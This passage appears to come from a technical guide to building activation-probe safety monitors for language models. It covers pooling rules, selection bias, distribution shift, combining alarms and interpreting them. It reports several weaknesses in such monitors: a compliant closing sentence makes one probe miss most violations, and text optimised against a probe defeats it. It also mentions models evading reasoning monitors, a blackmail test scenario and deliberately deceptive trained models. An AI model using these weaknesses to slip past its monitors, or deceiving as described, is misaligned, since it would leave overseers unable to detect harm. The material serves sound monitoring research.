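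They also left out the tokens that mark the chat format, which made up 53% of the tokens in a training text. These tokens are the same in harmful and harmless texts, so including them dilutes an average. A builder who pools over "all tokens" should check which tokens are included.

### When one word decides

Bajwa and Poesio got a different ranking for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. In one pair of examples, a user says that Bishkek is in Germany. The two replies are identical except that the sycophantic one ends with "Germany" and the candid one ends with "Kyrgyzstan".

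Last-token pooling did best, with an AUROC of 0.879 on arithmetic questions, which the probes had not been trained on. Mean pooling did worst. If only one token in a 14-token reply carries the difference and the noise is independent across tokens, the signal-to-noise ratio is √14 (about 3.7) times lower in the mean than at that token. The last token comes right after the deciding word, so it can carry the same information even when it is only a full stop. Attention pooling stayed competitive because it can learn which tokens to emphasize. In one example, it gave 38% of its weight to the deciding word.

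However, the success of last-token pooling depends on the template. If the replies ended with a polite sentence, the last token would be further from the evidence, and the method might lose its advantage.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared last-token, mean and maximum pooling on three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The probes had to tell true answers from false ones and positive reviews from negative ones. The table shows the change in AUROC relative to last-token pooling.

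| Task | AUROC, last token | Change with the mean | Change with the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of an answer | 0.957 to 0.969 | −0.016 to −0.007 | −0.101 to −0.051 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.968 to 0.983 | +0.006 to +0.015 | −0.078 to −0.043 |

Averaging token scores slightly lowered performance on answers, which may become true or false only at the end. It slightly improved performance on reviews, which usually express an opinion throughout, but these gains were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The maximum did worse in all six cases, but it was at a disadvantage because Sadeghi and Becker estimated the direction from last tokens only and then applied it to every token.

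### Training with one rule and reading with another

A direction that works with one pooling rule can fail with another. Suppose one token in a harmless 100-token training text scores 10 and the other 99 score −0.2. The mean is about −0.1, so a probe with mean pooling and a threshold of zero classifies the text correctly. The maximum is 10, so max pooling with the same threshold would misclassify it. Training on the mean hardly lowers the high score because the text is already classified correctly, whereas training on the maximum would lower it directly.

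Last-token training causes a similar problem. Hidden states in the middle of a text have different averages and vary differently from those at the end, so a direction that fits the end may give arbitrary scores elsewhere. Sadeghi and Becker infer this from their own results, which they say do not show how well a probe trained on every token would do. They also estimated the direction from averaged hidden states and scored each text by its highest token score, but this never beat using the last token.

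The Gemini results show that using the same pooling rule in training and scoring helps but is not enough. When Kramár and colleagues used the maximum for training as well as scoring, the false-alarm rate on long prompts fell from 43.97% to 7.76%, but the share of short attacks that the probe missed rose from 8.35% to 15.31%. With a weight of 1 for missed attacks, matching the rules hardly changed the false-alarm rate. Training on the maximum also means that the probe learns from much less of the data, because only the highest-scoring token for each head in each text affects the learned weights.

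Using different pooling rules in training and scoring does not always do harm. Anthropic's EMA probe outperformed the mean, although training had used the mean, because avoiding dilution on long prompts mattered more than matching the rules. Kramár and colleagues also took a probe trained with a ten-token rolling window and scored it by its maximum over single tokens. It missed 1.73% of long attacks, with 1.85% false alarms, about as good as the selected probe. The change may have done so little damage because a ten-token window is already close to a single token. However, results with the maximum varied much more between training runs, so they preferred to keep the rolling rule.

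Learned weights are another way to fit the pooling rule to the evidence. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) trained and tested three designs that pool over tokens and then over layers. They used Llama-3.2-3B and two collections of prompts, ToxicChat and WildGuardMix. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught.

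| Pooling | Learned parameters | F1, ToxicChat | F1, WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mean or maximum | 3,000 | 73.5 | 82.8 |
| One learned weight per token and layer | 100,000 | 80.5 | 86.0 |
| Multi-head attention network | 35 million | 84.5 | 88.6 |

The ranking on ToxicChat was the same for two other models. The gain is large, but not all of it comes from pooling, because the largest design has more than 10,000 times as many parameters as the simplest and changes the token vectors before pooling them with a mean or maximum. Comparing fixed pooling with one learned weight gives better evidence for learned pooling, because the classifier that follows is the same. The training and test prompts came from the same source, so these tests do not show whether the learned weights would still work under the kind of length shift that made attention fail in the Gemini study.

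### Presence and amount

The choice of pooling rule may matter little on single sentences. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, trained probes to recognise sentences about environmental, social or governance matters in company reports and news. The most accurate probe used the last token for environmental sentences and the maximum for the other two subjects. The confidence intervals extend 1 to 1.5 percentage points on either side, so a small lead for one rule could easily be chance.

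They also built artificial paragraphs with different numbers of sentences about a subject, and found that the probe's mean-pooled score rose with that number, as one would expect from an average. If k of n equally long sentences concern the subject and average a score of 3, while the others average 0, the paragraph's mean is 3k/n. The maximum rises sharply with the first relevant sentence and only slightly with each further one.

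A high mean is evidence that much of a text concerns a given topic, but a short passage on that topic can be enough to produce a high maximum or rolling mean. A single dangerous request inside a million tokens of code can therefore be detected with the maximum or rolling mean, but not with the overall mean.

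## Selecting a statistic and testing it on new data

A builder needs to know what the monitor is for before choosing the pooling rule, the order, the normalisation or the layer.

### From events to a shortlist

Factories have faced this problem for about a century. They use control charts, which plot a measurement over time and raise an alarm when it leaves set limits. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, describe the choice of what to measure as mainly an engineering decision. Engineers design one common chart, the CUSUM, around the smallest change that matters enough to detect quickly. The builder of a monitor can work in the same order:

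1. Name the events to catch. For each one, write down how many tokens it is likely to affect and how small an effect is still worth catching.
2. List the candidate statistics, and the direction in which each should move, before looking at any labels.
3. Sweep the candidates on one dataset and keep a handful.
4. Choose among these on a second dataset that differs from the first in source, length, subject or task.
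5. Fix the statistic, set the threshold on separate harmless cases, and report the results on a third dataset.

For a monitor of wrong answers, the datasets might be trivia questions, medical exams and questions about company documents. If the second dataset were another random sample of the trivia questions, testing on it could reveal that the chosen statistic had done well on the first by chance, but not that it works only on trivia.

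The best layer to probe can change with the dataset. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports the best layers for probes in three sizes of the Qwen3 model. For probes that read the last token before the answer, the median best layer was 58% of the way through the model on trivia questions and 83% on medical ones.

*Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) describes a stricter rule. To choose a layer for one question-answering dataset, it averages each layer's AUROC over five other datasets and uses the layer with the highest average in all later tests. *Grounding Probes* chose the layer by cross-validation on the training data alone. This also keeps the test data out of the choice, but it cannot show which layer will work on a different kind of text.

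### What a search costs

A large enough search will find a good-looking statistic even if none of the candidates works. A useless score has an expected AUROC of 0.5, but its result on a finite test varies. With m positive and n negative cases, the standard deviation is

√((m + n + 1)/(12mn)),

which is 0.041 for 100 of each. A sweep over 32 layers, five orders and four pooling rules has 640 settings. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, use a classical approximation for the best of K independent useless candidates. Its expected distance above the average, in standard deviations, is

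Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2K)),

where Φ⁻¹(x) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability x. For 640 settings this is 3.16, so the best useless setting would show an AUROC of about 0.5 + 3.16 × 0.041 = 0.63. If the builder also decides afterwards whether a high or a low value means trouble, the figure rises to 0.64.

Real settings are not independent, because neighbouring layers hold similar hidden states, and entropies of order 1 and 2 often rise and fall together. If every pair of settings has the same correlation ρ, the settings share part of their chance error. Picking the best one gains nothing from the shared part, so the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The table shows the expected AUROC of the best of 640 useless settings.

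| Cases of each kind | Independent settings | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

These are averages over many searches. With 100 cases of each kind and a correlation of 0.9, about one search in twenty would still reach 0.60 or more, because a lucky sample raises the scores of all the settings together.

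The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for multiple tests, divides the permitted chance of a false discovery by the number of tests. For a single statistic with 100 cases of each kind, an AUROC above 0.57 is significant at the 5% level. For the best of 640 statistics, the threshold rises to about 0.65. The correction is valid however the tests are correlated, but it is too strict when the settings are very similar.

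Geneticists, who test many related markers at once, often replace the number of tests with a smaller effective number. One formula in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* computes it from the eigenvalues λ of the correlation matrix of k tests:

1 + (k − 1)(1 − Var(λ)/k).

*Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* instead counts the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance. For 640 settings with a correlation of 0.9, the first method gives 122 tests and the second gives one. They would predict best AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.50, respectively, but the table shows 0.54, so neither method is a reliable shortcut here.

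Permutation avoids the problem, and *Gene-Based Tests of Association* describes it as the exact correction. The builder randomly shuffles the labels, repeats the whole search, and records the best AUROC, perhaps a thousand times. The best AUROC on the real labels should exceed at least 95% of those from the shuffled labels. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the scores, so it preserves the correlations between them. This takes little computation for a training-free statistic, but a trained probe must be retrained after every shuffle.

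Correcting for the number of statistics tried can show that the search found a real signal, but not how well the selected statistic works. Measuring that requires new data, on which a useless statistic has an AUC of 0.5 on average. If the second dataset is used to choose among several finalists, the best one's score is inflated again, so the procedure needs a third dataset. For example, with five useless statistics and 100 cases of each kind in the second dataset, the highest AUC will be about 0.55 on average.

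Choosing the best-scoring candidate inflates its score less when the candidates really differ. McLatchie and Vehtari note that this bias is negligible when one candidate is much better than the rest, and *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) describes it as mainly a small-sample problem. Aiersilan reports each probe at its best-scoring layer, but the probes reached at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA, so luck can hardly have added much.

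*Grounding Probes* describes a search for a probe that detects answers unsupported by their source passages. The researchers had scored about 944 configurations on one test set of 2,700 answers. To measure how much selection inflated the scores, they repeatedly chose the best of 84 combinations on a random half of the test set and scored it on the other half. Selection had inflated AUROC by only 0.002. The 84 combinations were similar, since each mixed one of four probes with another detector in one of 21 proportions. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that similarity among image classifiers likewise allows a shared test set to be reused more before its scores become misleading. But both halves came from the same benchmark, so this check doesn't measure performance on other data.

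### ProbeDrift: five degrees of shift

The best evidence on that question comes from Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They built a framework called ProbeDrift and trained more than 2,000 probes to predict how correct a model's answer is. They kept the test data and the number of training examples (1,800) fixed while making the training data less and less like the test data.

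They measured success with the prediction-rejection ratio. Suppose a monitor rejects a model's answers one at a time, starting with those it rates least reliable. If the ratings are good, the average correctness of the remaining answers rises quickly. The area A under this curve summarises the whole process, and the ratio compares it with random rejection and with an oracle that always rejects the worst answer first:

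(A_monitor − A_random)/(A_oracle − A_random).

For example, suppose two of four answers are right, and the monitor rejects them in the order wrong, right, wrong, right. The share of right answers among those that remain is 0.50 at first, then 0.67, 0.50 and 1.00, an average of 0.67. The oracle's average is 0.79 and random rejection gives 0.50, so the ratio is 0.17/0.29 = 0.57. The same ranking has an AUROC of 0.75. A ratio of 1 matches the oracle, 0 matches random rejection, and a negative value means the monitor tends to reject right answers before wrong ones. Unlike AUROC, the ratio works when answers can be partly correct.

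The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The short answers average about two words and the long ones about 37. Both probes are small neural networks that take as input the hidden states averaged over the answer. Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each token of its answer. It needs no training, so it is the same in every row.

| Training data | Example, for a test on science questions | Middle-layer probe, short answers | Last-layer probe, short answers | Sequence probability, short answers | Middle-layer probe, long answers |
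|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | Other questions from the same set | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Many other datasets | 200 examples from each of nine | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| One dataset, same task | Medical questions | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | Three sets of summaries | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | Summaries of dialogues | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.04 |

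On short answers from Llama, only one of the eleven trained methods beat sequence probability in any of the four settings with shifted data, scoring 0.59 against 0.57, and that method was a hybrid that uses sequence probability as one of its inputs. None beat it on short answers from Gemma-2-9B. On long answers, sequence probability was no better than chance, scoring −0.01 for Llama and −0.10 for Gemma, and the trained methods did little better once the data shifted.

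Stacey and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time. These figures are averages over both models and three datasets, and those in the last column also reflect training on many other datasets.

| Layer and tokens | Same dataset | Different task | Mean of two shifted settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, all answer tokens | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Last layer, all answer tokens | 0.52 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
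| Middle layer, last answer token | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Middle layer, random answer token | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Middle layer, prompt and answer tokens | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

A builder who tested only on the original dataset would see almost no difference between averaging the answer tokens and reading the last one. Under shift, averaging did better, and the last token did no better than one picked at random. (Two of the three datasets have answers of only a word or two, so a random token is often the last one or next to it.)

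In the comparison across six models, averaging scored higher on all six when the training data came from a different task, with a mean of 0.20 against 0.08 for the other method. When the training data came from many other datasets, both methods had a mean score of 0.27. The advantage of averaging therefore appears only when the training and test data differ greatly, and a test on a mildly different second dataset could fail to show it.

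The choice of training labels also matters, though it fits the pattern less well. Stacey and colleagues labelled the training answers with either AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency, or a language model acting as judge. The choice made little difference for short answers. They compared the two on one long-answer dataset, with the judge also grading the test. There, using the judge's labels instead of AlignScore's raised the ratio from 0.06 to 0.46 when the task changed. It also raised the ratio from 0.36 to 0.69 on the original dataset, so an ordinary test would have revealed the difference.

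Most of these results come from a single training run. When the researchers repeated one probe five times on Llama, its average over three datasets had a standard deviation of 0.05 when the task changed, so small gaps between methods mean little. But the drop from the first row of the main table to the other rows is much too large to be noise.

Hidden states still contain information about correctness under distribution shift, because linear probes trained on each dataset separately still work. But the relation between hidden states and correctness changes, so a direction that separates right from wrong summaries may separate something else in trivia answers. The effects of changing prompt length can be just as hard to predict. Kramár and colleagues' Gemini probes performed similarly on short prompts but very differently on long ones.

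These results show why the second dataset has to differ from the first. On the original data, good settings often score within a few hundredths of each other, and a search can produce gaps that small by luck. On shifted data, the same settings' scores can differ by 0.1 or more.

### One statistic, a profile or a mixture

A builder can avoid the search by choosing one statistic and its direction in advance. The measured performance is then not inflated by picking the best of many candidates, and there is no training data for new data to differ from. Sequence probability shows the appeal of this approach on short answers, as does the HeadEntropy average, which was competitive with trained probes on unfamiliar datasets. The risk is that the chosen statistic carries no information about the event, as with sequence probability on long answers.

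The opposite approach is to give a classifier the whole diversity profile. Two changes in attention that look alike at order 1 may differ at order 2, and a classifier can learn to use the difference. But four orders for each of the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B make 4,096 inputs per token. With that many inputs and only 200 labelled cases, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Averaging each order over the heads first leaves only four inputs but hides differences between heads.

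*Grounding Probes* shows the same overfitting with far more data. With 15,090 training examples and all 5,120 numbers in a hidden state, one probe had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data and 0.801 on the test set. Reducing the hidden states to 512 components before training raised the test AUROC to 0.894. Tuning the penalty on large weights worked at least as well, so the important thing was to limit what the probe could learn. Neither remedy makes a profile classifier safe when the data distribution shifts, because the classifier is still a trained probe.

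Combining two finished scores needs much less fitting. The same researchers averaged their probe's score with that of a separate detector that reads only the text. The detector alone reached 0.864 and the probe 0.894, while their average reached 0.9240 with the chosen weights and 0.9236 with equal weights. The weights hardly affected the ranking, but they did affect F1 at a fixed threshold, which was 0.820 with the chosen weights and 0.804 with equal ones. A builder who changes the weights should therefore set the threshold again.

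Stacey and colleagues tried a mixture that changes with the text. Their method, Hybrid Back-Off, measures how far an answer's hidden state lies from the training data and ranks that distance against those of the training examples. For the closest answers, it weights the probe and sequence probability equally. From the median distance onwards, it uses only sequence probability. On short answers with Llama, it scored 0.66 on the original dataset, 0.61 after training on many other datasets and 0.57 in the other three settings, the same as sequence probability alone. Backing off protects a monitor only if the fallback is reliable, and on long answers the method scored 0.20 on the original data, against 0.32 for the probe alone.

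### Several alarms

A builder can also keep several statistics separate and raise an alarm when any one crosses its threshold. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend a similar approach for factories, with a simple chart to catch large, sudden changes and a CUSUM or moving-average chart to catch small, lasting ones. A monitor for a language model could use a rolling mean to detect short bursts and an overall mean to detect faint shifts.

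Running several alarms together produces more false alarms. If each of k alarms has a false-alarm rate of a, the chance that at least one fires falsely is at most ka. If the alarms are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ, the same formula as for a maximum over independent tokens.

| Alarms, each at 1% | All triggered by the same harmless texts | Independent | Never triggered by the same harmless text |
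|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% | 2% |
| 5 | 1% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 20 | 1% | 18.2% | 20% |

False alarms also accumulate when a control chart uses several rules. According to the software company Analyse-it, the basic rule gives a false alarm about once every 370 observations on a stable process, and adding three other rules raises the rate to once every 91.75 observations.

A guarantee on each alarm's false-alarm rate therefore doesn't guarantee the same rate for the whole monitor, as *ReAP* (2026) points out about a robot monitor with two alarms. The builder can divide the permitted rate among the alarms, for example by splitting 1% into 0.2% for each of five. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) does this and notes that the alarms don't have to be independent. If the alarms overlap a lot, this is stricter than necessary, and the builder can instead raise all the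 thresholds together until the joint rate on harmless texts reaches the permitted level. Very low rates also need plenty of data, since a rate of 0.2% corresponds to only two false alarms in 1,000 harmless texts.

Whether to use one alarm or several depends on how well the builder can predict the event. Suppose each of five kinds of event raises a different statistic by three standard deviations, and all the statistics are normally distributed. A single alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate catches 75% of one kind and about 1% of the others. Five alarms, each with a 0.2% false-alarm rate, catch about 55% of every kind. The single alarm is better if the builder knows which kind to expect, but if all five are equally likely, it catches only 16% of events on average.

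This example favours using several alarms because each one catches cases the others miss. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found much less benefit from pairing real monitors of harmful requests. The study used seven monitors, four that read text and three that read internal states. With each monitor set to a 1% false-alarm rate, the best pair had a combined rate of 1.8%, nearly the sum of the two. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than independent monitors would. When Karne held the combined false-alarm rate to 1%, no pair beat the best single monitor if either score could raise the alarm. One pair did when its two scores were averaged.

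Requiring two alarms to agree reduces false alarms but can also miss more events. If two independent alarms each have a false-alarm rate of 5%, both go off on only 0.25% of harmless texts. If each catches 80% of events, independently, both catch only 64%. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a pair that caught every event with no false alarms, even under shifts that roughly doubled one monitor's false alarms, and presents this as better than either monitor alone. But the other monitor, a hand-written sentence parser, must already have been perfect on this test, because it had no false alarms by itself and a pair that must agree can only catch events that both members catch.

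### What labelled tests leave out

All these comparisons need labelled examples of the event, and for some of the most serious events nobody has reliable ones. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues this about strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to users named Alice, but such a model may just be reacting to the name. A model asked to play a deceptive character may just be following instructions. In other tests, the prompt may change what the model treats as true, so that its false statement is sincere.

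Mislabelled examples can add noise to a test, and they can also lead it to reject the right statistic. Smith and colleagues note that a detector could respond perfectly to strategic deception and still miss simpler reactions. A test that used those simpler reactions as its examples of strategic deception would count the misses as errors and reject the detector's statistic.

Labelled data contains no examples of failures that nobody has foreseen. For example, an attention head's small weights might become concentrated on fewer tokens, which clearly lowers the entropy of order 1 but hardly affects the entropy of order 2. If no labelled event involves such a change, order 2 may well perform best in the comparison, and the test will not reveal that choosing it made this change harder to detect. The ecologists' argument that the order is a value judgement therefore regains some force, because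 evidence about which order best detects known events cannot determine how much of that performance to give up for a chance of detecting unknown ones.

A builder can add a second, broader statistic with little loss of detection by the main alarm. In the example with normally distributed statistics, if the broader statistic is allotted 0.2 percentage points of the 1% false-alarm rate, the main alarm catches 72% of its events instead of 75%. The broader one would catch 55% of any unforeseen events that raise it by three standard deviations, but an unforeseen event may not move it at all. To get some indication of whether it will, a builder can leave out one whole kind of known event when selecting the statistics and then test on it, much as ProbeDrift leaves out a dataset. Labelled tests are also weak evidence about deliberate evasion. OpenAI has observed such evasion against monitors of written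 reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed the model to evade them.

Even a monitor that detects known events well may not produce alarms worth having. *RESCUE* (2026) applied five measures of detection and timing to robot monitors in 15 test combinations, and the monitors passed 61 of the 75 checks. But when the researchers counted the costs and benefits of acting on the alarms, none of the 15 did better than never intervening. Using the same alarms to send the robot into a recovery routine, instead of stopping and resetting it, cut the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13.

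## Working out what an alarm means

After an alarm, a reviewer has to decide whether to block the request, read the whole conversation or ignore the warning. The right choice depends on what the alarm is evidence of, which differs between summary statistics.

| Statistic | What an alarm supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of the token scores | One identifiable token scored high | Whether the rest of the text changes what that token means |
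| Mean of the token scores | The text scores high on average | Whether many tokens or a few extreme ones are responsible |
| Score at the last token | The hidden state at the end of the text scored high | Which earlier words led to it |
| Effective number of tokens | A head spread its weight as widely as a plain average over that many tokens would | Whether a spread that wide is a problem |
| Trained weighting | The text resembles the positive training examples | Which of their features it shares |

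A mean is easy to misread. A mean of 0.5 over 1,000 tokens could come from a score of 0.5 on every token, or from ten tokens that score 50 while the rest score zero.

An effective number has clear units, but how well it works as a warning can depend on the setting. For example, first-block attention entropy detected false answers well only when the question came with a passage.

### Splitting a score over tokens

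For a linear probe, a reviewer can find out exactly which tokens produced a high mean. The mean of the token scores equals the score of the mean vector:

(w · x₁ + … + w · xₙ)/n + b = w · (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n + b.

Token i contributes w · xᵢ/n to the score, which is the sum of these contributions plus the constant b. If b is zero and five tokens score 0, 4, 2, 0 and −1, they contribute 0, 0.8, 0.4, 0 and −0.2, which add up to the mean of 1.0. These contributions add up to the score before the probe converts it to a value between 0 and 1.

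A probe's score can't be split among tokens if the probe averages the hidden states and then applies a non-linear function. Suppose a probe multiplies the two numbers in its input vector, and a text has the hidden states (2, 0) and (0, 2). Each token scores zero, but the mean vector (1, 1) scores 1, so the score can't be attributed to either token alone. The small neural networks in ProbeDrift have this problem because they take averaged hidden states as input, but a network that scores each token before averaging does not.

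Another reason non-linear probes make an alarm harder to interpret is that the more a probe can compute by itself, the less its success reveals about the model, as the LessWrong post *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* argues.

An attention probe's score is the sum of each token's weight multiplied by its value. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) uses these products to plot which tokens and layers drove a probe's decisions. A plot of the weights alone can mislead, because a token with a large weight and a value near zero contributes almost nothing to the score.

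The maximum identifies a single token only if the builder scores each token before pooling. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), every probe except the attention probe first reduces the text to one vector. A maximum taken at that stage can combine values from many tokens.

Even when the score is split exactly among tokens, each share reflects more than the word at that position, because the hidden state there also carries information from earlier tokens. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) compared each token's contribution to a probe's prediction with how characteristic the token's word was of the predicted relation. The average rank correlation was 0.095 to 0.115, so a reviewer who looks only at the highlighted word may miss the reason for the alarm.

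### The contrast behind a trained probe

A trained probe can respond to any difference between its training classes. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, a probe trained to detect test prompts responded to format. It classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests after a language model rewrote them as benchmark questions, but almost none of those the model rewrote in an academic tone. It classified none of the conversational test prompts as tests.

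Training on all four combinations of purpose and format reduced the error on the rewritten requests to 7.2%, and the new probe recognised every conversational test prompt. However, those conversational prompts all came from one dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from instead of its purpose.

A probe's direction also depends on the wording of its training prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built directions for "being tested" by placing the same tasks inside 36 combinations of wording. Two directions built with the same wording from separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions built with different wordings. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and apparent test awareness ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, depending only on the wording.

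### An audit of compliance detectors

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) asked whether detectors of rule violations use the rule at all. Each test case pairs a rule with a scenario, for example a duty to delete personal data within 90 days and a company that kept data for 400 days. The cases cover 20 domains, including data protection, health privacy, finance and online platform policies. The researchers removed a field that stated the outcome, such as a fine.

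Their own probe subtracts the average hidden state of violating texts from that of compliant ones, and scores a new text by how far its last token's hidden state lies along the resulting direction. On Llama-3.2-1B it reached a mean AUROC of 0.952, and 0.939 with only ten labelled pairs per domain. The best guard model, a separate language model trained to classify such texts, reached 0.943.

The researchers then varied the rule. For each version, they refitted both the probe and a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only which words occur in a text.

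| Text | AUROC, probe | AUROC, bag of words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule and scenario | 0.952 | 0.896 |
| Scenario without a rule | 0.955 | 0.931 |
| Scenario with a rule from another domain | 0.955 | Not reported |
| Rule without a scenario | 0.563 | 0.588 |

Deleting the rule did not hurt the probe's performance, so the probe must have relied on whether the scenario sounded like a violation. The guard model with an AUROC of 0.943 receives the rule explicitly and cited the position of the right clause 91–95% of the time. But replacing the violated rule with one that permitted the conduct changed only 7.1% of its verdicts.

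A stricter test pairs each of two rules with each of two scenarios. One rule allows simplified checks on dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000, and the other swaps the limits. One scenario involves a retail account with $2,500, and the other an institutional account with the same balance. Each rule and each scenario appears once with a violation and once without, so neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the answer.

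On 200 such sets of four, the original probe scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on three models. The best probe trained on the crossed cases reached 0.670, and the guard model reached 0.535. Llama-3.1-8B, as a judge, scored 0.507 when it had to answer with a single token. It reached 0.849 on a sample of 40 sets when it could reason step by step first, so the task is solvable. An alarm from one of the faster detectors is a reason to read the case, but it does not show that a particular rule was broken.

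The researchers also varied the method:

| Method | Mean AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.952 | – |
| Mean over response tokens only | 0.932 | −0.020 |
| Maximum | 0.885 | −0.067 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.853 | −0.099 |
| Last token, with medians or trimmed means as class centres | 0.951 | −0.001 |

Averaging over all tokens did worst, and in 9 of the 20 domains it did no better than expected from selection alone. Most of the loss came from tokens outside the response, since excluding them recovered all but 0.020. The robust averages made no difference, so a few unusual training texts cannot have determined the direction.

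For the original probe, the level expected from selection is 0.714 instead of 0.5. The researchers measured this level by putting random directions through the same search over layers. A random direction usually picks up a little of the real difference between the classes, but in some layers it points the wrong way. The search keeps the layer where the direction works best, and the advantage carries over to the test data because the classes differ in the same way there. This effect does not vanish with more data, as the luck of a small sample would. On a sentiment dataset, the level was still 0.586 with 2,000 pairs.

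Using the last token gave the best AUROC but made the probe easy to manipulate. Adding one sentence in a compliant tone to the end of a text made the probe miss 72.4% of the violations it had caught, compared with 3.4% for the bag of words. Adding an opposite verdict at the start changed almost nothing. When the text ended with the rule instead of the scenario, AUROC fell to 0.668. An alarm from this probe depends heavily on how the text ends, which the comparison of pooling rules would not have revealed.

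The probe can still be useful even if it doesn't use the rule. When it picked the best of several responses to prompts with checkable instructions, the share of chosen responses that followed the instructions was 5.2 percentage points higher than with random choice. But in a test on 20 prompts, an attacker who could optimise text against the probe reduced that share from 70% to zero.

### Situations and coming actions

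Some builders want an alarm to go off before a model acts. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, 2026) tested three methods for this, and all three failed.

One method used a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original model. Its score stayed below the threshold in all 143 contexts taken just before the model's turn and in all 342 cases where the researchers supplied an unsafe opening and the model continued it.

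Another method used probes trained on the last token of unsafe openings in Llama-3.1-8B. The hidden states revealed the prompt's subject area almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). The best probe for predicting what the model would do next reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. In five of the six pairings of subject areas, probes trained on one area brought no gain in the other.

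The last method used emotion directions in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model could commit blackmail. The scores made sense as descriptions of emotion, but when two versions of the scenario began with the same text, their hidden states were indistinguishable until the texts diverged. Adding an emotion direction to the hidden states changed the model's behaviour, but tests with directions for unrelated subjects, such as cats and weather, weakened the case that the effect was specific to emotion.

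A text-generating model's hidden states depend only on the text so far, so two texts with the same opening produce the same states during that opening. A monitor reading those states cannot determine which continuation will follow. At best, it can estimate how often such an opening leads to harm. An alarm at that point can justify closer supervision, but it is weak evidence that the model was about to do something harmful.

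### Checks on the meaning of an alarm

Builders can test an interpretation before reviewers rely on it:

| Check | If the monitor fails | If the monitor passes |
|---|---|---|
| Matched cases that differ only in the target property | The alarm responds to something the cases share, such as their topic | Leftover differences in wording may explain the success |
| Shuffled labels | The procedure could have produced a similar score without any real labels | The score reflects the labels, but perhaps through a shortcut |
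| A baseline that reads only the text | The test gives no evidence that the probe adds anything to the words | A better text classifier might still catch up |
| The same cases under a second statistic | The evidence may lie in only part of the text | Both statistics may rely on the same shortcut |

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on five models to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on data similar to their training data. Schwarz then tested them on pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it during an authorised investigation. On the main set of 70 pairs, AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. At the original thresholds, the probes flagged 94–100% of the harmful requests but also 69–99% of the harmless ones. A standard false-alarm test had not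 revealed this problem, because the probes flagged at most 1.2% of its harmless prompts.

An alarm from these probes mostly means that a request concerns a dangerous topic. New probes trained on the matched pairs reached at least 0.980, so hidden states contain the distinction that the original probes miss. But a word-based classifier trained on the same pairs reached 0.955, so the pairs also differed in wording.

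Noël applied the shuffled-label check to published scores for test awareness, which measure how far AUROC lies from 0.5 at the best layer. Directions built from shuffled labels reached 70–116% of the published scores. But the check cannot show what a real signal represents, so a probe that detects only benchmark formatting could easily pass it.

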